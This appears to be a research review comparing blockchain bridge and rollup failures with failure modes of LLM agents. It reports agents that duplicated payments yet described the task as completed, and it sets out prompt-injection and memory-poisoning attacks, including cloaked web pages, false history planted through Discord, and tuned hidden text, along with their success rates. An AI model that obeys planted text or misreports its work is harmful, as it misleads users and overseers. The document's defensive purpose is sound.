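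LayerZero Labs now requires several independent RPC sources, with different providers, hosting and locations, to agree before its verifier signs. An attacker who floods the outside provider should then only be able to delay transfers. The company is also writing a second version of its verifier software in another programming language and will require both versions to sign. This protects against a bug in one version, but both would still approve a false event if they read the same false data.

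Separately written programs can also share bugs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students independently write 27 versions of one program and ran a million tests on them. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

OpenZeppelin passes on advice from SEAL 911, an emergency response group for cryptocurrency hacks, to compare answers from several independent RPC providers and treat any mismatch as a possible attack. The comparison has to use the answer that the signer received. LayerZero's monitoring tools were receiving correct data, so comparing that data with another provider's would have shown nothing wrong. LayerZero Labs says it is developing alerts for differences between its verifier's view of a chain and other observers' views.

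### Agents that believe their tools

An agent that asks a server for a price or a meeting time is in much the same position as a bridge's verifier. It may know exactly which server replied and still receive a wrong answer. Researchers have tested how agents handle false information from tools, other agents and websites, but not as a comparison with bridges.

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave language models a calculator that returned wrong answers. The models often repeated the wrong answer, even for sums they could do correctly without the calculator. Warning them that the tool might be wrong helped them notice. Newer models are probably better at spotting bad arithmetic, but arithmetic is an unusually easy case because the model can work out the answer itself. If a calendar server reports that Dana is free on Friday, the model has nothing to check that against.

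An agent can also pass a mistake to another agent. Huang, Zhou and colleagues, in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, introduced errors into the work of one agent in a team and measured how much the team's performance dropped. It dropped least in teams where one agent supervised the others. Performance also recovered when agents could challenge each other's messages, or when an extra agent inspected them. These checks work best on errors that a careful reader can find in the message itself, such as a bug in code, and are less useful against a false meeting time, which looks just like a true one.

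The closest parallel to KelpDAO is a website that shows agents something different from what it shows people. In October 2025, SPLX, an AI security company, built a site about an invented designer. Human visitors saw an ordinary professional biography, while AI tools received a page that described her as a saboteur. The tools repeated that description as fact. In a second test, a job applicant's page showed AI tools an inflated CV, and an AI ranked her well above where her real CV had placed her. Like LayerZero's monitoring tools, a person who opened the page to check it would have found nothing wrong.

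The remedy used for bridges is to get the fact from a second source that doesn't depend on the first. If an email from Dana proposes a new time for an important meeting, the user can phone her. Having another agent read the same email doesn't help, nor does replying to it if someone has taken over her account. A phone call is too much trouble for most meetings, so it makes sense to save such checks for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments.

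### When language models make the same mistakes

Developers often have a second model review the first one's work, and they may choose one from another company in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested how often models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one of the leaderboards, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

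Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. Larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more alike as models improved. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

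Both papers tested models that are now well behind the best, so the exact figures may have changed. They also measured performance on benchmark questions, which is quite different from deciding whether to approve an action. Still, a developer who adds a second model should not multiply the two error rates, as in the one-in-10,000 example. Strong models' errors can be correlated even when the models read different data, and giving them the same false document adds another shared cause of error.

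### Language models as bridge validators

*LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (Rahman, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find flaws in a bridge and recognise attacks on it. The models reviewed source code or the record of a completed session but, despite the title, did not attest to any messages. Both sides of the bridge ran on one computer, so the test did not cover false reports about another chain.

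The team built a small bridge for the Solana blockchain with a secure version and four flawed ones. They modelled one flaw on Wormhole's and another on a flaw in Cashio, a stablecoin that lost about $52.8 million in 2022. In the third, the program checked that a request named the right administrator but not that the administrator had signed it. In the fourth, it let the caller choose which outside program would handle the bridge's tokens. The team confirmed that an attack on each flawed version worked and that the secure version blocked the same attacks.

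The team tested five open-weight models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, making six configurations. Each reviewed every input 100 times, producing 16,800 responses in total. The models were not told in the prompts whether anything was wrong. The team recorded separately whether a model reported a problem and whether it identified the actual flaw. The table shows correct diagnoses out of 400 attempts, 100 for each flaw.

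| Configuration | Code without comments | Code with comments | Transaction records |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 218 | 306 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99 | 202 | 104 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 98 | 254 | 191 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 95 | 214 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63 | 269 | 113 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 188 | 0 |
| **All, as a percentage** | 24% | 60% | 25% |

The alarms barely distinguished the flawed programs from the secure one. Given code without comments, five of the six configurations flagged at least 97% of the flawed programs, but they also flagged the secure one in at least 93% of runs. Some alarms on the secure program may have been justified, because it lacked the four planted flaws but had at least one other weakness.

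Majority voting among the models would not have helped much. No configuration found the missing signature check in the code in more than 15 of 100 runs, so a majority would almost always have missed it. A majority would also have judged the secure bridge insecure nearly every time. This shows that the models failed on the same inputs, although Rahman and colleagues did not set out to measure correlation and four flaws are a small sample.

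The missing signature check was much easier to spot in the transaction records, where five configurations identified it in at least 96 of 100 runs. But they raised almost as many alarms when the real administrator made a legitimate change. They seem to have been reacting to the change of administrator, since the records didn't show who had signed. The other three flaws were correctly diagnosed from the records only 6% of the time on average.

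Some models flagged failed transactions more often than successful thefts. Llama-3.3-70B flagged all 400 blocked attacks but only 100 of the 400 successful ones. That would be a serious weakness in a case like KelpDAO's, where the message that released the money passed every check on the destination chain.

None of the five models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so a stronger model might do much better. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded 7,200 answers and agreed on 98.9% of them. The team settled the rest using rules written in advance. Both graders worked from the same description of each flaw, which made grading far easier than finding the flaw, but an error in a description could have caused both to grade incorrectly.

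The comments in the code raised the rate of correct diagnosis from 24% to 60%, mostly because some of them described the missing check. For the missing signature check, which no comment mentioned, correct diagnoses fell from 30 to 20 out of 600. The models were therefore relying partly on the comments. Rahman and colleagues suggest testing misleading comments next, including ones that falsely say the code is safe.

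## When records of the same state disagree

The report that led KelpDAO's bridge to release its tokens was false when the verifier signed it. A report can also be true when someone signs it and out of date when someone else acts on it, or true but acted on twice. These are cases of state desynchronisation, in which two components act on records of the same facts that no longer agree. It has at least four forms:

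- A component acts on an event before the event is final, and the event then disappears.
- A component processes one event twice, because its record doesn't show that the event has already been dealt with.
- Two programs interpret the same transaction differently.
- A component checks a fact and acts on it after the fact has changed.

Bridges and rollups provide good examples of the first three. Research on agents has mostly dealt with the second and fourth.

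### A deposit that disappears after the mint

Suppose a bridge has locked 100 tokens and issued 100 wrapped tokens against them. Alice deposits 10 more tokens, and the bridge mints 10 wrapped tokens without waiting for her deposit to become final. A reorganisation, in which the chain switches to a different version of its latest blocks, then removes her deposit. These numbers are invented for illustration.

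| Moment | Alice's tokens on the source chain | Alice's wrapped tokens | Tokens locked in the bridge | All wrapped tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deposit | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| After the deposit and the mint | 0 | 10 | 110 | 110 |
| After the reorganisation | 10 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| After Alice redeems her wrapped tokens | 20 | 0 | 90 | 100 |

Alice has gained 10 tokens, and the other holders' 100 wrapped tokens are backed by only 90. Nodes often put a displaced transaction into a later block, which would repair the records. The loss becomes permanent if something prevents this, such as Alice having spent the same 10 tokens elsewhere in the new history.

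Hu and Ruan (2026), in *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses*, observe that bridges and rollups often import one chain's finality into another chain with different timing, validators and fault assumptions. If the source chain's history changes after a mint, the destination chain has no rule for undoing that mint, so the two records can disagree even though both chains followed their own rules.

"Final" can also have several meanings, and *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (Yee, Song and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four. An entry may be in the log permanently. Its place in the order of transactions may be fixed, which settles its effect even if nobody has computed it yet. The participants may have computed the resulting balances and agreed on them. Or the result may be one that even an emergency rewrite of the chain's history can't change. A withdrawal from a rollup has to wait until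 the participants agree on the balances.

A rollup user can easily mistake an early stage of a transaction for the last one. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain ZK Rollups* (Chaliasos, Firsov and Livshits, 2024) describes four stages. A transaction is pending at first, "preconfirmed" when the sequencer puts it in a block, committed when its batch reaches the base chain, and final only when the base chain has checked the proof. A wallet may show the payment as done long before it is final.

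Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *FAMULET*, studied how transactions become final on Polygon's validity-proof rollup. A transaction reaches "fast" finality on the rollup itself and "hard" finality when its proof is on Ethereum. A reorganisation of Ethereum can still undo a transaction that has only fast finality, so applications that move assets between chains typically wait for hard finality.

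Waiting for hard finality protects a bridge from paying out on a deposit that later disappears, but users' money can get stuck if finality never arrives. The rollup's record then shows a completed transfer that the base chain never confirms, and a bridge waiting for confirmation stalls. To test for this failure, the team built a tool that sent the rollup large numbers of generated transactions and watched for any that prevented hard finality. It found twelve new bugs in Polygon's rollup and one in Scroll, another rollup. The developers confirmed and fixed all thirteen and paid bounties for them.

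### One message on two copies of a chain

In September 2022, Ethereum replaced miners with validators who put up stake. Some miners kept the old system running as a separate chain, EthereumPoW, with its own currency, ETHW. At the split, both chains had the same accounts and contracts, including those of the Omni bridge, which connected Ethereum with Gnosis Chain.

An attacker sent 200 wrapped ether from Gnosis Chain through the bridge and collected it on Ethereum. The attacker then submitted the same message to the bridge's copy on EthereumPoW and stole 200 ETHW, which was worth far less than the same amount of ether. BlockSec's *Reveal the “Message’’ Replay Attacks on EthereumPoW* (2022) reports that the firm detected such attacks on 16 September and warned the public two days later, after seeing more. The Block's *BlockSec detects replay exploit with ETHPoW tokens* (2022) gives the same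 amount for the first attacker.

The bridge did check where the message was meant to go. Each chain has an identifying number, and the contract compared the number in the message with one in its own storage. But the split had copied the storage too, so the contract on EthereumPoW still held Ethereum's number. The contract should have read the number from the chain it was running on. BlockSec suggests it failed to do so because its code was old, and notes that the check had worked until the chain split.

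A list of used messages would not have stopped this replay, because each copy of the bridge kept its own list and a message used on one copy still counted as unused on the other. A unique message number prevents a second payment only if both payments are checked against the same list.

### One balance in two places

On 2 February 2022, the day of the Wormhole theft, the programmer Jay Freeman reported a bug that would have let an attacker create unlimited ether on Optimism's rollup. Optimism's software was a modified version of Geth, the most popular program for running an Ethereum node. Geth keeps each account's balance in the account's own record. Optimism had moved the balances into a token contract and changed most of the code to read them from there.

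One operation still used the old location. When a contract on Ethereum destroys itself, the software pays the contract's remaining balance to an address the contract names, then sets the balance to zero. *Attacking an Ethereum L2 with Unbridled Optimism* (Freeman, 2022) explains that Optimism's version made the payment in the token contract but cleared the balance in the account record, which was no longer in use. A contract with 10 ether could pay out 10 and still have 10.

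Nobody exploited the bug. Freeman searched the rollup's history and found that one person had triggered it, on Christmas Eve 2021, without realising that it could create money. That person worked for Etherscan, which runs a website for viewing blockchain records. No alarm had gone off, and Optimism admits in its *Self-Destruct Inflation Vulnerability Postmortem* (2022) that it would not have detected an attack automatically. Optimism upgraded its own systems in about three hours. It disclosed the bug on 10 February and paid Freeman $2,000,042, according to The Block's *Ethereum scaling startup Optimism discloses ‘critical bug’ fix* (2022).

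Freeman argues that such a bug is more dangerous than an ordinary bridge theft. When a thief empties a bridge, the operator notices and can replace the money. Counterfeit ether inside a rollup looks like any other ether. An attacker could withdraw it slowly, or spend it on other tokens until nobody could tell the honest trades from the rest. A large fraud should show up if somebody compares the rollup's total supply with the ether locked on Ethereum, but the comparison would not show which balances were false.

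The fix was three lines in a file the original change had not touched, so reviewers who read only the changed files could not have seen the fault. Optimism adds that Ethereum's standard tests would have caught it, but the company had not been running them because its other modifications made many of them fail.

The repair could also have caused nodes to disagree. If some had applied the new rule and others the old one, they would have computed different balances from the same transactions. Optimism's *Critical Security Update* (2022) urged operators to upgrade quickly "to avoid falling out of sync". The new software also had to keep the faulty behaviour for blocks before number 3,135,900, or a node replaying the rollup's history would have reached a different result.

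### When the referee enforces the bug

An optimistic rollup's dispute process, which is meant to catch wrong balances, may miss this kind. The rollup's published rules define what each transaction should do, but in a dispute, the contract on Ethereum reruns a single step of one particular compiled program and accepts its result. Ye, Misra and colleagues (2022) point out in *Specular* that the contract therefore enforces whatever the program does, including its bugs. If all the validators run that program, they compute the same wrong balance and none of them objects. A validator whose software follows the published rules can object, but it will lose the dispute.

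The program used in a dispute also differs from the one validators normally run. Developers replace some of its parts and compile it for a simpler kind of processor that a contract can simulate. A rollup therefore has three versions of its rules: the published specification, the everyday software and the dispute software. A mismatch between any two could allow a false withdrawal or block a correct one.

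Ye and colleagues propose that the contract check Ethereum's rules directly, one instruction at a time. Validators could then use any software that follows the rules, and a single validator with correct software could defeat a false claim. They built a rollup this way from two existing Ethereum programs, changing 99 lines of one and 148 of the other. The contract still has to implement the rules correctly, but it is much smaller than a node program, so it is easier to verify.

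In 2022, Optimism's developers were instead working on a plan to accept a result only if enough of several separately compiled programs agreed, and otherwise to halt the chain until people settled the disagreement. That would catch a bug in one program, but each extra program would make every dispute more expensive, and someone would have to approve each program. Specular describes a weakness in the rollup designs of the time but does not report a theft.

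The NSA describes a similar problem with MCP, though it doesn't mention rollups. Implementations interpret the same message differently, and one component may rely on an assumption that another breaks. In the NSA's example, one travel assistant connects a request with an earlier email about a holiday, while another treats the request as new. A rollup has a specification that shows which program is wrong, but no specification defines the correct reading of an ambiguous request in English.

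### Facts that change while an agent is thinking

Suppose the agent sees that Dana is free on Friday at ten and books the slot. If someone else took the slot after the agent checked the calendar but before it booked, the agent acted on outdated information. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this error in agents that use language models.

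They started from the AgentDojo tasks and kept the 66 that needed at least two tool calls and did not involve prompt injection. In 56 of these, they judged that a later call relied on data that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in between. This count measures how often the opportunity for a change arises, not how often a change would happen, which depends on the service and on whether an attacker is waiting.

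They then tried three defences with GPT-4o, now an old model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced their number from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of them in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Joining two calls into one tool worked much better, at least in reducing the delay between the check and the action. In a set of workplace chat tasks, that delay fell from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 because the model no longer ran between the two steps.

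With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. The paper does not explain why the initial 12% is so far below 56 in 66. The timing result is more useful, and the delay may be worse with newer models if they reason longer before each call.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that changed after the agent had looked at them and before it clicked. In one case, the user asked for a ticket for at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. In others, the last item sold out, a one-time password expired, or an advertisement appeared where a button had been.

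All ten agents failed on at least one type of change. Agents that identified a button by its code in the page often still found it when the layout changed, while those that clicked at screen coordinates hit whatever was now there. Neither method helped when a price changed or a password expired, because the correct button had not moved.

The team's defence monitors the page while the agent plans, and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. This shortens the dangerous period from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but can't eliminate it because a browser can't freeze a page while the agent decides. Constantly changing advertisements might also trigger many cancellations.

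Little research has addressed this problem so far. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, found only two papers on it, *Mind the Gap* and a study of browser agents.

### A payment whose confirmation never arrived

Suppose a user asks an agent to charge a customer $50. The agent sends the request to a billing service and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, the service may have charged the customer but its reply got lost, or the service may still be processing the request. The agent can't tell these cases apart from the missing reply alone. The table shows how many times the customer ends up paying.

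| What happened to the first request | Give up | Retry at once | Look for the charge, and retry if there is none | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The charge went through but the reply got lost | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The service is still processing it | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The key in the last column is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to the request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once, and returns the result of the first attempt if the key arrives again. This makes the request idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once.

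Looking first fails in the bottom row because the charge isn't there yet. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no amount of checking can fix this unless the agent knows how long a request can take. An agent that always finishes the job must eventually retry if its first request never arrived. Before that retry, it can't tell a lost request from a very slow one, so it will also retry when the request is only slow, and the customer will pay twice.

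Li tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email, social media posts, support tickets, databases and software deployment. The test software made some requests fail in chosen ways and counted the actions the services actually performed. When a reply got lost, six of the strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked the service before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the first request was still in progress, the same six models duplicated it in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered a request twice, they produced duplicates in 74% of runs. In that case the agent gets an ordinary success message, so nothing prompts it to check.

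These rates apply only to runs in which Li caused a failure, and they don't measure how often real services fail. They are probably too low in one respect, because the instructions told the agents to do everything exactly once, which few users would think to say. Without that instruction, the duplicate rate for requests still in progress rose from 58% to 71% across the six models in that comparison.

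The payment is one of the easier cases because Li's billing service accepted keys and listed new charges immediately. Most of the other services did not accept keys, and some of their lists were two or three minutes out of date. Strong models made fewer duplicates when they had no list to check (13%) than when they had one (about 30%), because without a list they usually asked a human operator, whereas they relied on an available list even when it could not yet show the request.

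The duplicates were also hard to notice afterwards. In 90% of the runs that produced one, the agent reported the task as completed.

### Comparing the remedies

A bridge deals with an uncertain event mainly by waiting. Li tried this with agents, using software that held back a retry for a set time and then checked again. In one test, the slow request always took 90 seconds. In the other, it took anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours.

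| Policy | Done exactly once, 90-second delay | Done exactly once, unpredictable delay | Average time per task, unpredictable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special policy | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then look | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then look | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available for every action | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys available, with software to attach them | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

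Waiting works well if the delay has a known limit. A bridge can use a blockchain's rules to determine when a block is final, even if the wait is sometimes longer than usual. Li says few online services document how long a request can stay in progress, so an agent cannot determine when it has waited long enough.

Unique numbers are the better remedy for repeated actions, but agents need a different kind from bridges. A bridge's contract assigns a number to Alice's deposit when she makes it, and the message keeps that number however many times a relayer delivers it. MCP has no firm rules for renewing, revoking or reusing access tokens, and the NSA warns that this can let an attacker replay a message. The replay protection the NSA recommends would reject an exact copy of the agent's payment request, but it would not stop the agent from writing a second request for the same payment with a new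 number and timestamp. To prevent that, the agent needs an idempotency key that identifies the payment the user wanted and stays the same in every request for it.

MCP does not require this. The NSA warns that the protocol does not enforce idempotency and that developers may implement it badly or overlook it. A server can declare that a tool is safe to repeat, but the declaration is only a hint.

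Models can also misuse a key. In Li's tests with slow requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In two other retries, the agent made up a new key, and both caused duplicates. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) offered models a valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. Since a label can affect a model's choice this much, it seems safer for ordinary software to create one key for each intended action and attach it to every attempt.

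Re-reading a fact just before acting takes little effort, and it is the obvious remedy for an outdated calendar slot or price. But the fact can still change in the short time between the check and the action, and the check can create false confidence. When Li's software notified GPT-6 Sol that it would check before any retry, the model escalated to humans less often, and its duplicate rate on slow requests rose from 50% to 71%.

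The gap between checking and acting disappears only if the service does both in a single step. A rollup's contract already does this by accepting a new state root only if the operator's old root matches the one in storage. A shop could do the same by letting an agent submit an order to buy at no more than $600 and refusing it if the price is now higher. Agents can't add this themselves, so they depend on each service to offer it.

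The last remedy is to undo the mistake. A blockchain transaction either completes or leaves the contracts unchanged, though the sender still pays the fee. That protection covers only one chain, so the reorganisation in Alice's case undid the deposit but not the mint. Communities have sometimes rewritten a chain's history after a disaster, but Yee and colleagues warn that this gets harder with time, because later transactions depend on the ones being reversed.

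Researchers have built several systems that let agents undo a series of steps, but they work better for files and databases than for messages or payments. AgentRewind, for example, restores the agent's own workspace but treats calls to outside services as irreversible. Li counts a double charge as a failure even if the agent later refunds it. This seems right, because the customer's card may have been declined elsewhere before the refund.

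### What agents have instead of a ledger

All these remedies are easier to apply on a blockchain because its users agree on the order of transactions, which Yee and colleagues call the ground truth. If two nodes record different balances for Alice, both can replay the same transactions under the same rules to find out which record is wrong. But after Ethereum split, each chain had a complete and consistent history, and neither history showed that the Omni message belonged only to the other chain.

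An agent works with a mail server, a calendar, a billing service and perhaps its own saved notes. Each has its own history, and they share no agreed order of events. If the notes list Dana's meeting for Friday and the calendar lists it for Thursday, either entry may be the more recent, and replaying one record won't show which. A bridge's operator can at least detect an error by comparing the total of locked tokens with the total of wrapped ones. A company can similarly compare its invoices with its charges, but most of what an agent does has no totals to compare.

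The practical substitute is to decide in advance which record is authoritative for each kind of fact, such as the billing service for charges and the calendar for meetings. An agent should check that record before acting and use its own notes only as a reminder of where to look. Those notes can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with them. For example, an agent that has charged a customer twice will usually have recorded only one successful payment.

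## False memories carried between sessions

An outsider can also put false information in an agent's notes. Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, a false note can mislead the agent weeks after the email it came from has left the context window.

### How agents store and find memories

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's long-term memories into facts, records of past tasks, and procedures (reusable lists of steps). A false procedure can do the most harm because the agent follows it directly.

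An agent may save a memory because someone tells it to, or because it has standing instructions to save whatever seems useful. It may also save a finished task as a procedure. When a conversation gets too long for the context window, the software may have a model replace it with a summary.

The simplest way to retrieve memories is to put all of them in the context window every time. Many systems instead use a vector database, which stores each memory with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software computes an embedding for the user's request and returns the memories with the closest embeddings, perhaps the top ten. This finds memories on the same subject regardless of who supplied them. In other systems, a separate model picks the relevant memories. Several users or agents may share one store.

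### Three ways for a memory to be wrong

Suppose an agent has stored a note that Dana's company wants its invoices paid into a certain account. The note may be outdated because the company has changed banks. The agent may have mistaken an instruction about one invoice for a general rule. Or a thief may have sent an email designed to get the note stored. The note could be identical in each case, but the thief chooses the account and can word the note so that a search for invoices will find it.

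Even without an attacker, summarising can make a claim look better established than it is. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested whether models that condense text preserve the warning that a claim of authorisation is unverified. Five small models that compressed text into memories lost the warning's meaning in 36% to 90% of cases, compared with 10% to 13% for ordinary summarisers. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a finding that memory-writing software records permissions nobody granted, even in ordinary use.

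An attacker can benefit from the same loss of provenance (a reliable record of where something came from). Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, describe agents that read an instruction on a web page and save it as the user's own habit or workflow. In their tests on tasks derived from the AgentDojo benchmark, models not told to track sources did this at least 95.8% of the time. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that checking the memory's wording afterwards cannot recover the lost source.

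### The ElizaOS experiments

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), Patlan, Sheng and colleagues studied ElizaOS, open-source software for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and use social media. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million in total. The researchers began with an ordinary prompt injection, using a reply on the social network X to ask their agent to send 0.001 ether. The agent sent it, first on a test network and then with real money. Marking outside text as data stopped that attack.

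It did not stop attacks through memory. ElizaOS kept conversations from all users and platforms in one database. The researchers inserted false history through the chat service Discord, and when a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address. This transfer took place on a test network. In the study, real money moved only in the prompt injection attack.

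The team then built a benchmark with 135 multi-step tasks, such as transfers, trades and votes, and 564 attacks. They placed the same core text either in a tool's result or in the agent's memory. Against the strongest of the four main models, attacks in tool results almost never worked, but false memories worked 55.1% of the time. The researchers put the false memories straight into the model's input, so this figure doesn't account for the difficulty of planting them. The models tested are also old now.

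Extra training helped much more than warnings in the prompt. On a simpler set of 31 tasks and 121 attacks, it cut the attack success rate against one small model from 85.1% to 1.7%. The training examples were also blockchain requests with false memories, so the protection might be weaker on other subjects.

### Where newer attacks succeed and fail

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the stages separately. They hid text in documents to make assistants store a false memory about the user, then tested whether the assistants retrieved it in a later session and whether they acted on it. The table covers cases where the memory was meant to change the agent's actions and the later request was on a related subject.

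| Model | Stored the false memory | Memory retrieved later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The models differ mainly in the first column. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the false memory, but when the memory was in its context, the model acted on it in 60% of cases. This suggests that it is best to stop an attack before the agent writes anything to memory.

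The whole attack worked between 3% and 66% of the time on related requests, depending on the model, and at most 5% of the time on unrelated ones. These rates reflect a determined attacker, since the team had tuned the hidden text automatically. A simpler attack from earlier work got GPT-5.5 to store the false memory only 2.5% of the time. All six models now have successors.

The software around the model also affects how easily an agent's memory can be poisoned. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, that used the same model. The attacker's text got into OpenClaw's memory 34% of the time and influenced a later session in 17% of those cases. For HERMES, the rates were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES saves more freely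 and loads its memory at the start of every session, which makes it better at remembering but also easier to poison. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent runs a search.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared five memory systems over much longer periods. They added an attacker's text to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Luna and text tuned to each memory system:

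| Memory system | Stored at least part of the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the attack worked | Runs in which it worked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |

Graphiti did best even though it always stored the text. It returns short facts about how things are related rather than whole records, and in one run the team inspected, those facts left out the attacker's instruction.

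The attacks became much weaker in a test that mixed different kinds of work and first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. They affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. But with Memora, the attack still worked at least once in 45% of runs, and a single success may cause serious harm if the affected task is a large payment.

### Reports from deployed assistants

There is less public evidence about attacks on real users, and several of the known cases are demonstrations. According to Patlan and colleagues, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in 2024 on a personal ChatGPT account that outside text could add false memories or delete existing ones. Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 of their attacks on each of three public assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory 24 times, and Kimi stored it 22 times. The problem therefore exists outside the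 laboratory, but the researchers had chosen attacks that had already worked, so the results don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

Dash and colleagues list "real-world incidents" involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but don't separate researchers' demonstrations from attacks by criminals or companies. The Microsoft report, from February 2026, describes people who plant recommendations in assistants' memories for profit. Yang and colleagues cite a cryptocurrency-stealing campaign that the security company Socket found in 34 software packages in May 2026. These brief references don't show how many users lost anything because of a false memory.

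### Reusing a memory without reusing a permission

A bridge should reject a message it has already paid out on, but the same rule would make an agent's memory pointless. A note that Dana prefers to meet on Fridays is worth keeping only if the agent can use it every time it schedules a meeting with Dana.

The Merkle root that some bridges store is a closer match. The contract can check many messages against one root, but it pays out on each message only once. An agent could likewise consult a memory often and still require a new permission for each payment.

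*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a design much like this one, although it builds on information-flow control rather than on bridges. Software outside the model records each memory's origin when the agent writes it. If an untrusted memory suggests where to send a payment, the agent may pay only if two independent trusted sources confirm the destination or the user approves the payment. The user's approval works once and only for the named tool, recipient and amount, so it becomes invalid if anyone changes the recipient afterwards.

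In Louck's tests on eight models, attacks that disguised a memory's origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences and never against this one. A program also checked all 3,270 reachable states of a small model of the system, with three memories and up to two sessions, and found no violation. Both results assume that the origin labels are correct. If an attacker controls a trusted tool, its false output gets a trusted label, so the design calls for two sources.

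### What an origin label can do

Xu and colleagues also store a memory's origin separately from its text, so a model can't rewrite it. A claim in a summary gets no more authority than its least trusted source. The agent may use a memory from a web page to look something up, but a purchase needs a recorded confirmation from the user. In their tests, no unauthorised high-risk action passed this check, and confirmed actions still went through. If the labels are correct, the absence of unauthorised actions follows largely from the rule, just as an agent can't call a tool that the software has removed.

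Some systems instead estimate how much to trust a memory from its wording. This is easy to exploit by stating a falsehood confidently. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that such statements received high trust scores.

Labels also work poorly as one factor in a search ranking. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on Aegis, the author's own memory product, which adds a bonus to the similarity scores of memories from trusted sources. At the default setting, the bonus could make up for a similarity gap of up to 0.175. The false memories had gained 0.32 in similarity by being worded like the questions users would ask, so the defence made no measurable difference. A larger bonus kept them out, but it also kept out everything else from untrusted sources. When the correct answers came from such sources, accuracy fell to about 4%. Karunanidhi suggests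 reserving some places in the results for each kind of source, but has not built this.

A false memory can also have an accurate label. Storing the labels on a blockchain would make them hard to alter, but Zhu, Li and colleagues note in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) that a blockchain cannot determine whether retrieved information is true.

### Separating, reviewing and deleting memories

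Giving each user a separate memory store would have stopped the attack that crossed from Discord to X in ElizaOS, but it would not protect a user whose own agent reads a malicious email. Separate stores for different kinds of work would help only a little more, because Yang and colleagues found that false memories caused most of their harm in the kind of work they were written for.

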